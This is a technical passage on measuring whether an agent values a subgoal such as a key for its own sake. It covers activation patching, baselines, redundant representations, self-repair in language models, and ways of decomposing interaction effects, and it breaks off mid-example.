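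Grant and colleagues call such a part of the network a hidden pathway. They built a small network that sorts two inputs into class A and two into class B. When they added the average difference in activations between the classes to each B input's activations, the network classified both as A. For one of the two, the entire score for A came from a unit that is inactive on all four natural inputs, so the patch's apparent success on that input isn't evidence of how the network normally recognises A. Researchers looking for a represented chest often use the same kind of average difference, between mazes with and without the chest.

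Even a value from a real run can produce an unnatural state. Suppose the natural values of two activations fill a disc of radius r. If the first activation comes from a run at the disc's right edge and the second from a run at its top edge, each value is ordinary, but the combination lies 1.41r from the centre, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes prevents this. They also found that three common methods, including distributed alignment search, all moved language models' activations away from their natural distribution.

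In key mazes, the unfamiliar combination is a reachable key with a low m. A maze with a key and no chest can produce this combination without patching, so researchers who control the agent's training have a strong reason to include such mazes in it.

Some unnatural activations are harmless. The change may lie in a direction that later layers ignore, or in an activation of which they use only the sign. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being tested. For a claim about the degree of terminality, a divergence is harmless if it does not affect the readout. But a patch that looks harmless in some contexts can change the output in others. In an extended version of their small network, the network classified the patched input as A until a separate context activation passed 0.75, and as C above that, although this activation normally does not produce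 class C below 1. One should therefore test a patch in several kinds of maze.

Their proposed remedy adds a penalty to the search for the direction to patch, based on the distance between the patched activations and the average of natural activations that encode the intended values. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on this penalty instead of on the network's behaviour reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the patches still worked more than 99% of the time. The directions also transferred better to a different arrangement of classes.

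This approach is promising but limited. Grant and colleagues point out that a smaller divergence does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive, and that the penalty removes harmless differences along with harmful ones. The penalty also needs natural examples of the intended state. When they applied an earlier version to a 7-billion-parameter language model, the dataset contained few such examples, and they had to generate more. If an agent has never been in a maze with a key and no chest, it may have no natural state to use as the penalty's target.

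### A procedure for choosing the baseline

1. Decide what absence means before looking at the key's value. A missing chest is a good default. Check that it changes the activation in question.
2. Take the value from a matched run without the chest, and use the same value in the runs with and without the key. The run without the key is the right source for the direct share, but it does not represent the chest as absent. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score language models' answers, suggests zero only when there is no contrasting pair.
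3. Check that the patched activations look natural. Grant and colleagues suggest finding the most similar natural activations, fitting a flat surface to them, and measuring how far the patched activation lies from it. To see whether the distance matters, add the same displacement to ordinary activations. If the readout changes, the divergence is harmful. This test is only approximate and can miss effects that appear in other contexts.
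4. Report at least two baselines, and name the main one in advance. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used zero for its main experiments and repeated them with means. For a key, a missing chest and a walled-in chest make a better pair, because both can come from matched runs.

If the two baselines give different shares, the check in step 3 helps to explain why. Suppose the share is 20% with a missing chest, 22% with a walled-in chest and 40% with zeroed activations. If only the zeroed activations lie far from natural ones, the researcher should trust the first two figures and report the 40% as a probable artefact. If all three sets of activations look natural, the key's direct value probably depends on the level at which the researcher fixes the end, so no single baseline describes it fully.

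## Check for redundant pathways that carry the end

If the network represents the end in two places and the researcher has found and patched only one, the other still carries information about the end during the patched run, even when the baseline is well chosen. Part of the key's instrumental value then remains and looks like terminal value.

### A network with two copies

Suppose that the readout is

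V = 2k + 10 max(m₁, m₂),

where m₁ and m₂ both represent the chance that the chest will open. Each is 0.1 without the key and 0.9 with it, so in ordinary runs the readouts are 1 and 11, as in the additive network.

| Run | m₁ | m₂ | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Key | 0.9 | 0.9 | 11 |
| Key, with m₁ as if there were none | 0.1 | 0.9 | 11 |
| Key, with both as if there were none | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 |
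| No key, with m₁ as if there were one | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| No key, with both as if there were one | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 |

A researcher who has found only m₁ overwrites it in the run with the key, sees no change in the readout, and calculates a direct share of 100%. The same happens with m₂ alone. Overwriting both gives the true share of 20%. The residual share also comes out wrongly as 100%, because the readouts are still 11 and 1 when m₁ is set to 0 in both runs.

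In the run without the key, restoring m₁ to its with-key value raises the readout by 8. Restoring m₂ instead also adds 8, but restoring both adds only 8, although the separate effects sum to 16. Restoring m₁ alone therefore recovers everything the end contributes, even though removing it alone has no effect. A gap like this between restoration and removal suggests that something else also carries the end.

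### How to read the gap

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the gap with logic gates. If either of two components is enough to produce an output (an OR gate), removing one has no effect and restoring one has the full effect. If the output needs both (an AND gate), it is the other way round. A network can also simply add its copies together:

| Readout | Fall when m₁ is removed | Rise when m₁ is restored | Direct share from patching m₁ alone |
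|---|---|---|---|
| 2k + 10 max(m₁, m₂) | 0 | 8 | 100% |
| 2k + 5m₁ + 5m₂ | 4 | 4 | 60% |
| 2k + 10 min(m₁, m₂) | 8 | 0 | 20% |

The network that adds its copies shows no gap, yet its measured share is three times too high. So the absence of a gap doesn't rule out a missed copy, and one should also compare the patch with a real change to the maze, as Mini and colleagues did when they moved the cheese. In this network, the key adds 2 points in a pair of mazes without a chest, but 6 points in the mazes with a chest when m₁ is set to 0 in both runs. That difference shows that something other than m₁ is still carrying information about the chest.

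A gap can also appear without a second copy. On the probability scale, the additive network's readout falls by only 0.047 when we remove m but rises by 0.269 when we restore it, because the scale is nearly saturated in the run with the key. Comparing a patch with a deletion can also mislead. Khemais constructs cases in which patching any one part flips the network's decision and deleting any one part does not, even though the parts' effects add up. Each patch moves the readout by 1.5 and each deletion by 0.5, and a flip requires a change of more than 1. One should therefore measure the gap on an uncompressed scale, with both values taken from the matched runs. Even then, the gap may come from an interaction between the key and the end, which has to be measured separately.

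### Patching a language model one layer at a time

Arghal and colleagues found what looks like extreme redundancy in GPT-OSS-20B. Using pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, they patched layers 7, 15 and 23 separately at four places in the text: the whole grid, only the changed squares, and the points just before and just after the model's reasoning. In 456 runs, patching a single layer never changed the chosen move, but patching all layers at once always did. In control pairs where both grids had the same correct move, the chosen move stayed the same in all 144 runs, so patching does not simply disrupt the model.

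Their probes could nevertheless decode much of the grid from layer 15 alone. A researcher who found the goal in that layer, overwrote it and watched the model's moves would have concluded that the moves did not depend on the goal.

The chosen move is a coarse measure, so it would not show patch effects too small to change the move. One of the untested layers might also have behaved differently. Patching all layers worked only at the grid or at the token just before the move, so its success is less informative than it sounds. Overwriting every layer at the grid is almost the same as showing the model the other grid, and overwriting every layer at the last token more or less copies the other run's answer.

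### Self-repair

A component may also contribute little until another one is removed, which interpretability researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter language model that was completing factual sentences. When they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and the late feed-forward layers, which tend to lower the score of the model's favourite answer, lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70% of the loss. If a key-collecting network compensated equally well for the loss of the represented end, patching the end in the additive example would lower the readout by 2.4 points instead of 8, and the measured direct share would be 76% instead of 20%.

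In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same phenomenon when they removed single attention heads in several model families on ordinary training text. The amount of repair varied widely from one token to the next and sometimes exceeded the damage from the removal, so you can't correct a measured share by assuming a fixed rate of repair such as 70%.

Some self-repair comes from rescaling rather than from a backup. Transformers divide the residual stream by its overall size before computing the output. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this, though they warn that the figure is rough. In a key maze, a patch that shrank the stream would amplify the key's own contribution and make the key look more terminal than it is.

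There is also good evidence that many components that seem to step in were active all along. *Copy Suppression*, a 2023 study of GPT-2 Small, examined two heads that suppress the name the model is about to give. When the heads that supply the name are removed, these two have less to suppress, and the paper attributes 39% of the self-repair to them.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is the general explanation. They had four language models judge statements true or false, and found the one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. They then weakened and reversed these neurons' signal in steps, instead of deleting it. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably and roughly in proportion to the change, with no sign of a threshold at which a backup switches on. Fifty-two of those 68 were counterweights, which push against the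 signal and so push less when it weakens. Dividing by the stream's size explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate.

For measuring a key's value, it matters whether the compensating component is a counterweight or a backup. Consider the readout

V = 2k + 15m − 5m,

where the last term comes from a later component that reads m and opposes it. If we patch m to 0.1 in the run with the key, both terms change, the readout falls to 3, and the share is 20%. This is correct, because the opposition is part of how the represented end ordinarily affects the valuation. A counterweight of this kind needs no correction. A backup that gets its information about the chest from somewhere else does.

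A proportional response doesn't distinguish a backup from a counterweight. The two-copy network's readout can also be written as 2k + 10m₁ + 10 max(0, m₂ − m₁), where the last term is a backup that contributes nothing in ordinary runs. With m₂ at 0.9, this term grows in proportion to how far we lower m₁. A better test is to fix m₁ at 0.1 in two mazes, one with the chest and one without, both with a key in reach. The backup contributes 8 in the maze with the chest and 0 in the other, whereas a pure counterweight contributes the same amount in both.

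### Which backup heads are really backups

The best-known backups are in the GPT-2 Small circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John. Three attention heads do most of the copying of the right name to the output, and the circuit's discoverers labelled eight others as backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three main heads changes the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) reports the same pattern when whole groups of heads are removed, although removing the backups from the intact model could improve the result.

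In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) checked the eight labelled heads individually. They measured how far removing each head lowered the preference for the right name, first with the main heads in place and then without them. For one head, L10H2, the effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31, as one would expect of a backup. Two others grew by 0.10 and 0.07. Another, L11H2, went from −0.36 to 0.24, which means it weakened the preference for the right name in the intact model but strengthened it once the main heads were gone. For three of the eight, the effect changed by at most 0.02, so they do not noticeably back up the main heads, at least on this measure.

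Restoring each of the three components helped the model more than removing it hurt. They probably overlap with something other than the main heads. This gap can suggest that a component has a substitute, but finding the substitute requires removing components together.

### An agent can read the end again

The maze itself is a further source of redundancy for an agent. After the researcher edits the representation of the chest, the chest is still in the observation, so any later computation with access to the observation can recompute the end.

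Some agents seem to improve their plans over several passes within a single move, and they may repair an edit to the represented end in the same way. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes a network that runs its three layers three times per move and feeds the last layer's output back to the first. Bush and colleagues found that the plans decoded from agents of this type seem to improve with each pass. Taufeeque and colleagues report that showing such a network the first observation ten times before it moves raises its solve rate by 4.7%.

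Suppose that in the additive network, V = 2k + 10m, m moves half of the remaining distance on each pass towards the value that the observation supports, which is 0.9 when the key is in reach. If we set m to 0.1 once, it recovers to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 over three passes, so the readout is 10 and the key seems to keep 90% of its value. If we reset m to 0.1 after every pass, the readout is 3 and the share is 20%.

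If the readout is a critic's output at one moment, the edit only has to last through all the passes of that step, but if it is the agent's behaviour over a whole episode, the edit has to continue at every step. Reusing the value stored at the start is risky, because the agent moves and its surroundings change. It is safer to run a second copy of the network alongside the first, on the same maze without the chest, make it follow the first one's path, and copy its representation of the end into the first at each step. This roughly doubles the computation.

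Language models that reason in text can also recover the end from what they have already written. If the model has written that it needs the key to get through the door, it can read this sentence later, even after the researcher edits its representation of the door. The edit must therefore be in place before the reasoning starts and last until the model has chosen its move.

### Remedies and their costs

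The simplest remedy is **joint patching**, which overwrites every known copy in the same run. It takes no more compute than a single patch, but it only works for copies that the researcher has found. If the copies all write along one direction of the residual stream, a single downstream edit can remove them all. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) recommends removing directions instead of units, because ablating one unit that tracked the difference between function words and content words hardly affected the model's predictions. Training had spread the feature over many units. A shared direction still has to pass the checks for dormant pathways, and editing it does not stop a later layer from reading the observation again.

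One can also freeze later components suspected of being backups at the output they had in the unpatched run with the key. In the two-copy network, the backup term is 0 in that run. Freezing it there and patching m₁ gives a readout of 3, which is the right answer even if we never find m₂. Gong and colleagues froze the heads they had identified in GPT-2 to confirm that those heads carried the repair. Removing the main heads then sharply reduced the preference for the right name.

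Freezing a counterweight, however, is a mistake. In the network V = 2k + 15m − 5m, it would hold the last term at −4.5 while m fell to 0.1, making the readout −1 and the direct share −20%. Freezing everything after the represented end is also wrong, because in a deep network the end may reach the readout mostly through later components. The patch would then have very little effect, and the key would look terminal again. One should freeze only components that have passed the test for a backup, plus the factor that divides the residual stream, which Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing when ablating.

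**Path patching** changes what one component receives from another and leaves all other connections alone, whereas an ordinary patch affects everything downstream of it. Suppose we have patched m and suspect that a late layer reads the chest directly from the observation. We can then give that layer observation activations from a maze without a chest, while every other component still receives the originals. If the readout falls further, the late layer was getting information about the chest through a path that bypasses m.

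Path patching is the most precise of the remedies, but a network has many paths. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads in 12 layers, which makes 9,504 pairs in which one head can feed a head in a later layer. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse patches and using path patching only after these have narrowed down the candidates.

If the researcher doesn't know where the other copies are, trying all combinations quickly becomes impractical. The same 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. A greedy search takes much less computation but tends to miss copies. In the two-copy network, it would remove m₁, see no change, and discard it as irrelevant. With m₁ gone, removing m₂ lowers the readout by 8, so the search would report m₂ as the only representation of the end. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes the opposite failure, in which a search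 by restoration finds only half of an AND gate. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) recommends combining removal with restoration, which adds little computation. In the two-copy network, restoring one component at a time in the run without the key would find both m₁ and m₂.

Even this can miss some backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component when one studies components one at a time in the intact model. Their method first removes the known components, then ranks all others by how much their effect on the output has grown. It takes two runs per candidate and two shared ones, or 284 runs for the 141 remaining heads of GPT-2 Small. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.941 at picking out the eight labelled backups, against 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they removed other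 sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the method responds to which heads are missing and not just to the damage. Because of the doubts about three of the labels, the exact score is less meaningful than it seems, but the advantage over the other methods is large.

### Patching too much

Adding activations to the patch until the key's value stops falling can remove too much. A patch that covers everything the key changes amounts to removing the key, so it no longer isolates the end. In the two-copy network, patching m₁ and m₂ leaves the correct 20% of the key's value, but adding k to the patch leaves 0%.

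We should therefore decide when to stop looking for copies by varying the chest, not the key. We can take two mazes without a key, one with a chest that opens anyway and one with no chest, and fix the known copies at their no-chest values in both. If the readout still differs between the mazes, we have missed a copy. In the two-copy network, suppose both copies are at 0.9 with the chest and 0 without it. The readout is then 9 with the chest and 0 without it. Fixing m₁ alone changes neither readout, and fixing m₂ as well makes both 0. Each activation we add should pass the same acceptance tests as the first copy.

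Patching more heads can remove less of the effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small lowered the preference for the right name by about 3.7, while replacing only the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered it by about 4.8. The other heads help while the circuit is intact but push towards the wrong name when the circuit's outputs are replaced. A missed copy usually makes the key look more terminal, so a share of 80% needs a longer search than a share of 20%. Neither figure is a strict upper limit, however.

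Sometimes the search ends with an activation that responds to both the key and the chest, and no direction within it separates the two. In that case one should report the share both with and without this activation in the patch. If the shares are 15% and 45%, the true value lies somewhere between them, but the data do not determine where.

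## Measure the interaction between the subgoal and the represented end

Removing the represented end from the run with the key can change the readout by a different amount than restoring it in the run without the key, even when a researcher has patched every copy of it. The difference is the interaction (INT), the part of the key's effect that appears only when both the key and the represented end change. The measured degree of terminality depends on whether one counts this part as direct or indirect.

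Some interaction is likely, because the value of a means is roughly the value of its end multiplied by how much the means raises the chance of reaching it. If the chest is worth 10 and the key raises the chance of opening it from 0.1 to 0.9, the key is worth 10 × 0.8 = 8 as a means. If the chest is worth only 5, the same key is worth 4. The key's effect depends on the value of the end, and this dependence is the interaction.

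In the extreme case, the whole effect is interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie of a drug that activates proteins in the body and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins have any effect alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, although the drug works. The network V = 10km works the same way, with the key in place of the drug and the represented end in place of the proteins.

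### Three parts from four runs

Subtracting the pure direct and pure indirect effects from the total effect leaves

INT = V(1, m₁) − V(1, m₀) − V(0, m₁) + V(0, m₀),

so TE = PDE + PIE + INT holds for every network by arithmetic alone.

Consider a toy network with an interaction term,

V = 2k + 10m + 5km,

in which the key is worth more when the chest is more attainable. As before, m is 0.1 without the key and 0.9 with it.

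| Run | k | m | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Key | 1 | 0.9 | 15.5 |
| Key, with m as if there were none | 1 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| No key, with m as if there were one | 0 | 0.9 | 9 |

The total effect is 14.5, the PDE is 2.5, the PIE is 8 and the interaction is 4. The direct share is 17% (2.5/14.5) if the interaction counts as indirect and 45% (6.5/14.5) if it counts as direct.

We can also fix m at the same value in both runs:

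| Value of m in both runs | Readout with the key | Readout without the key | Difference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 31% |
| 0.9 | 15.5 | 9 | 6.5 | 45% |

In the additive network, all four shares were 20%. Here the difference grows by 0.5 for every 0.1 added to m, a linear increase that a simple product of k and m produces. If a real network's differences jumped at some level of m, the network would probably be treating the chest as either attainable or not, and the shares would depend mainly on whether one fixed m above or below the jump.

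### Interaction from an incomplete patch

Patching only some copies of the end can produce an interaction by itself, so one should rule this out before assigning the interaction to either side. In the network whose readout takes the larger of two copies of the end, patching one copy gives an interaction of −8, and patching both gives 0.

Missing one factor of a product has a similar effect. In the expected-value network V = 2k + pw, p is the chance of opening the chest and w is its worth. Suppose the key raises p from 0.1 to 0.9 and also raises w from 8 to 10, because the agent can open the chest sooner and its reward counts for more. If we patch only w, the interaction is 1.6 and the direct share is 82%. If we patch p and w together, the interaction is 0 and the direct share is 20%. An unexpected interaction is therefore a reason to search for more of the represented end.

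Finding no interaction is less informative, because the interaction is exactly zero whenever the key leaves the patched activation unchanged, as in the gating network, even if most of the key's value depends on that activation.

In the network 2k + 10m + 5km, by contrast, patching more of the end doesn't remove the interaction, because the key itself multiplies m. Only this kind of interaction needs a rule for assigning it.

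### Removing and restoring measure different effects

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the two usual directions of activation patching estimate different quantities in a transformer. Restoring a component in the run without the cause gives the PIE, while removing it from the run with the cause gives PIE + INT. Most researchers use removal and often interpret the result as the component's own contribution.

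In the toy network, restoring m raises the readout by 8 (55% of the total effect), and removing m lowers it by 12 (83%). The library *reward-lens* offers both operations and uses removal by default. It describes removal as a test of whether a component is necessary and restoration as a test of whether it is sufficient.

The interaction arises because information can bypass the patched component. Each transformer layer also passes the residual stream on unchanged through a skip connection. Later layers then combine the patched component's output with the information that bypassed it, usually nonlinearly.

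Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, illustrated the general problem with AZT, a drug for AIDS. AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and both the pneumonia and the antibiotics affect survival. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. We then have to give pneumonia two values at once, its level with AZT where it affects survival directly and its level without AZT where it determines the antibiotics.

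Avin and colleagues show that controlled experiments can't identify such an effect. In their example, painkillers don't cause this problem, because the headaches they treat don't affect survival by themselves. Statisticians call a variable in pneumonia's position a recanting witness, after a witness who gives one account and then withdraws it.

As Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out, the skip connection guarantees a recanting witness for every component of a transformer, since the residual stream feeds both the component and the route around it. This matters less in a network than in medicine, because a researcher can run the mixed case directly. The effects still may not add up, but the researcher can measure the discrepancy.

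### How large the interaction can be

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive a formula for the size of the interaction. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two inputs, and δ_B the change in everything that bypasses it. Then

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B and |INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ ‖δ_B‖ max ‖H‖.

H is the matrix of the readout's second derivatives, H̄ is its average over the region between the four runs, and the norm ‖H‖ is the readout's strongest curvature in any direction. In the toy network, m changes by 0.8 and k by 1, and the second derivative that links them is 5. The formula gives 0.8 × 5 × 1 = 4, which matches the result from the four runs and is the largest value the bound allows.

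The interaction is therefore small when the two inputs have similar effects on the network, and zero when the later layers only add the component to its bypass. To see how much this matters in practice, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several language models by the effect of removing each head, and again by the effect of restoring it. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

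| Task and change to the prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement, one word made singular or plural | GPT-2 Small | 0.996 |
| Mary and John, the two names swapped | GPT-2 Small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 Small | 0.603 |
| Completing a later year, starting year changed | GPT-2 Small | 0.513 |
| Mary and John, all names replaced and none repeated | GPT-2 Small | 0.509 |
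| Mary and John, all names replaced and none repeated | GPT-2 Medium | 0.15 |
| Completing a later year, starting year changed | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The lowest figures probably exaggerate the disagreement. A rank correlation gives a head with almost no effect as much weight as an important one, and tiny differences can reorder heads whose effects are all close to zero. Larger models have more heads, so this could account for part of the drop.

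But important heads also change rank. The next table shows the effects and ranks of four heads of GPT-2 Small on the sentences about Mary and John with all names replaced. Each effect is a change in the model's preference for the correct name, and the ranks are out of 144 heads.

| Head | Effect of restoring (PIE) | Effect of removing (PIE + INT) | INT | Rank by restoring | Rank by removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
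| L9H9 | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 | 2 | 142 |
| L5H5 | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 | 19 | 2 |
| L8H6 | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 | 133 | 1 |

L9H9 and L9H6 copy the right name to the output. Restoring either one helps a great deal, but removing L9H9 does little harm, and removing L9H6 strengthens the model's preference for the right name. L5H5 and L8H6 are part of the mechanism that detects the repeated name and steers the copying heads away from it. Restoring one of them has almost no effect, because the rest of the mechanism has no repeated name to work on.

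A represented end could behave like either pair, so a researcher who only removed or only restored it could badly underestimate how much of the key's value depends on the chest. The four runs used to measure the interaction include both operations, so no extra runs are needed.

We cannot infer the cause of the interaction from its sign. A negative value can suggest a backup, but it also occurs in three of the labelled backup heads that do not noticeably back up the main ones.

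### Close pairs and toy models can hide it

The one difference within a matched pair should be large enough to change the represented end. Comparing situations that hardly differ keeps the interaction small, but it can also hide the mechanism one wants to study. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues only swapped the two names, both prompts still contained a repeated name, and L5H5 dropped from second place to outside the top 26. Likewise, comparing two mazes where the key is reachable but lies in slightly different places would give almost no interaction, because the chest would be equally attainable in both.

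A small edit does not guarantee a small interaction either. The prompts in Vig and colleagues' gender-bias task also differ by a single word, but the task's correlation is only 0.603.

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers that the compiler Tracr builds from short programs. In 99 of 129 such transformers, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs, so a measure of terminality that works on them may still fail on a trained agent.

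The interaction can also vary a lot between situations. For 22 of the 26 heads in the known circuit, the standard deviation of the PIE across prompts was larger than its average. An average interaction near zero could therefore come from strong positive interactions in some mazes and strong negative ones in others, so one should look at the individual pairs of mazes before averaging. If the readout is a count of moves, the interaction is noisier than the effects it comes from. Four independent counts with standard errors of 5 percentage points each give an interaction with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

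### Rules for assigning the interaction

Suppose the patch is complete and an interaction remains. The table shows how much of the key's value would count as terminal under each of four rules in three networks. In the second network, m is 0 without the key and 1 with it. The third is the gating network, in which g is always 1.

| Rule | 2k + 10m + 5km | 10km | k(2 + 8g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the interaction as indirect | 17% | 0% | 100% |
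| Count the interaction as direct | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| Split it equally | 31% | 50% | 100% |
| Keep all interaction separate, with the end's absence as the reference | 14% | 0% | 20% |

**Counting it as indirect** fits the definition of the degree of terminality, because the interaction disappears if the end does. It also gives the right answer for 10km, where a key has no value without a chest. Medical researchers follow the same convention. For instance, *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* includes this interaction in the percentage of an effect that passes through the mediator.

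*A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) gives examples that support the convention. In one, acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it causes cancer only while the reflux continues. The whole effect is then interaction, but inflammation is still the route by which reflux causes cancer.

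Their most exotic example resembles the key even more closely. Clownfish are all born male, and one adult male in a group becomes female. The group needs her to reproduce, but she also needs a male from the group. The key similarly has two roles in the network 10km, since it makes the chest attainable and the agent needs it to open the chest. Nobody would say that such an agent wants keys for their own sake.

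The weakness of this rule is that something can depend on an end without being valued for that end. Some people enjoy cooking for its own sake, but only when they have guests. If the guests cancel, they no longer enjoy it, even though they weren't cooking merely as a means to having guests. If the term 5km records something like this, counting it as indirect makes the key look more instrumental than it is.

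Counting the interaction as direct measures how much the key adds when the end is already at the level it would have with the key. This resembles Ward and colleagues' test of intention, which guarantees the outcome. It gives the right answer for the cooks, since they would still enjoy cooking if the guests were certain to come.

But the rule classifies the key in 10km as entirely terminal, which is clearly wrong. Raising m in the run without the key does not guarantee the chest, because a later part of the network still multiplies m by k. The chest therefore contributes nothing until the agent has a key. The rule works only if the patch makes the network treat the chest as secured with or without a key.

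**Reporting the range** from 17% to 45% avoids choosing between these two rules. It shows how far they disagree, and when the range is narrow, the choice hardly matters. However, the ends of the range are not limits on the degree of terminality. Fixing m at 0 in both runs gives 14%, which lies outside the range, because even without the key the network represents a 10% chance of opening the chest. In the gating network, the range shrinks to a single value of 100%, although the chest accounts for 80% of the key's value. For 10km, the range runs from 0% to 100%, which is useless, even though the right answer is obvious.

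**An equal split** follows from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory that divides a joint gain by averaging each participant's contribution over all the orders in which they could join. With two participants, the key and the end, each gets half of the interaction. In the first network this gives 31%, the same result as fixing m at 0.5, halfway between its two ordinary values.

The split is symmetrical and always adds up to the total, but those properties have little to do with whether an agent wants something for itself. The half of the product 10km credited to the key is not terminal value in any ordinary sense. The result also depends on how finely the researcher divides the end. If the chest's attainability and worth are separate factors in a three-way product, the key gets a third of the interaction instead of half.

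The interaction can be reported as **a separate third share** rather than assigned to the direct or indirect effect. VanderWeele's three-way decomposition does this, and it describes the network more fully than any single percentage. In the first network, the PDE is 17% of the total effect, the PIE is 55% and the interaction is 28%.

Lee (2024), in *Direct, indirect, and interaction effects based on principal stratification*, objects that the interaction in this three-way decomposition is zero for anyone whose mediator is present with or without the cause, even if the cause and the mediator interact strongly in that person. The gating network's mediator is present either way, so the decomposition counts all of the key's value as direct.

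VanderWeele's four-way decomposition solves this by separating the reference interaction from the rest of the PDE. With the reference at m = 0, the first network's total effect of 14.5 is the sum of a controlled direct effect of 2, a reference interaction of 0.5, a mediated interaction of 4 (called INT here) and a PIE of 8. The separation requires two more runs with m set to 0, one with the key and one without it.

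The formulas in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* allow any reference level, but the choice affects the controlled direct effect and the reference interaction. With the reference at m = 0.9 instead of at the end's absence, these are 6.5 and −4, while the other two parts stay the same.

Lee prefers to merge the two interactions, which gives shares of 14% direct, 55% indirect and 31% interaction. The direct share then equals the residual share, so it is correct for 10km and for the gating network. Lee acknowledges that no decomposition is best for every purpose. The argument also covers only mediators that are either present or absent, and the preferred version changes when the treatment and control are swapped. This asymmetry is less troubling for a key, because having no key and no chest is a natural starting point. Merging hides whether the key changes the represented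 end or merely depends on it, so it is better to report the four parts and let readers merge them.

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, instead use training to remove the interaction. They attach a new output stage to an existing network, with one internal vector for each human-labelled concept, such as "climb" or "dive" for an aircraft controller. During training they penalise any difference between the joint effect of the concepts and the sum of their separate effects. This could make an agent's values much easier to read. But the measured effects then belong to the new stage, so they don't show how the original network valued a key. The penalty also discourages the multiplicative interactions that ordinarily give a means its value.

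The best default is to count the interaction as indirect, treat the controlled direct effect when the end is absent as the terminal part, and report both interactions alongside it. This default is wrong if the end is only a condition for valuing the key, as the guests are for the cooks.

Percentages stop being useful when the parts of the total effect have opposite signs. In V = 4k + 10m − 5km, for example, the key matters most when the chest is out of reach. The total effect is 7.5, the PDE is 3.5, the PIE is 8 and the interaction is −4. The direct share is 47% if the interaction counts as indirect and −7% if it counts as direct, while the PIE alone is 107% of the total. In such cases, it is better to report the parts in the readout's units.

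### Testing whether the end is a purpose or a condition

The maze used to test the represented end, in which the chest opens without a key, can also help distinguish a purpose from a condition. The key is useless in this maze, but the chest is still attainable, so the researcher can measure the key's value without patching anything.

Suppose one network computes 2k + 10m + 5km, as before, and a second computes 2k + 10m + 5um, where u is 1 when the agent has a key that it needs and 0 otherwise. In ordinary mazes u equals k, so the two networks have the same outputs, and they also have the same interaction if we patch only m. In the maze with the chest that opens by itself, m is 0.9 and u is 0, so the key adds 2 + 5 × 0.9 = 6.5 points in the first network and 2 in the second.

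If the key keeps its extra value in that maze, the interaction probably doesn't come from the key's usefulness, and there is a case for counting it as direct. If the extra value disappears, the interaction is instrumental.

The main risk is that the agent hasn't learned that this chest needs no key. The extra value would then reflect a false belief that the key is still necessary. The researcher can check this by giving the agent a choice between walking straight to the chest and making a detour to a useful object other than a key. But the cleanest solution is to include chests that need no key in training, with a visible mark. This training encourages the network to represent whether a key is needed, and the researcher can then look for u and patch it together with m.

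## Turn the effects into a reported degree of terminality

The effects are measured in the readout's units, such as points of reward, while a degree of terminality is a percentage. Dividing an effect by the total effect (TE) always gives a percentage, but we can read it as a degree only if all the parts of the total effect have the same sign and the total is well away from zero. These conditions apply to both the direct share and the residual share, which is the better measure of terminality.

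### When the key counts against itself

Suppose the readout is

V = −2k + 10m,

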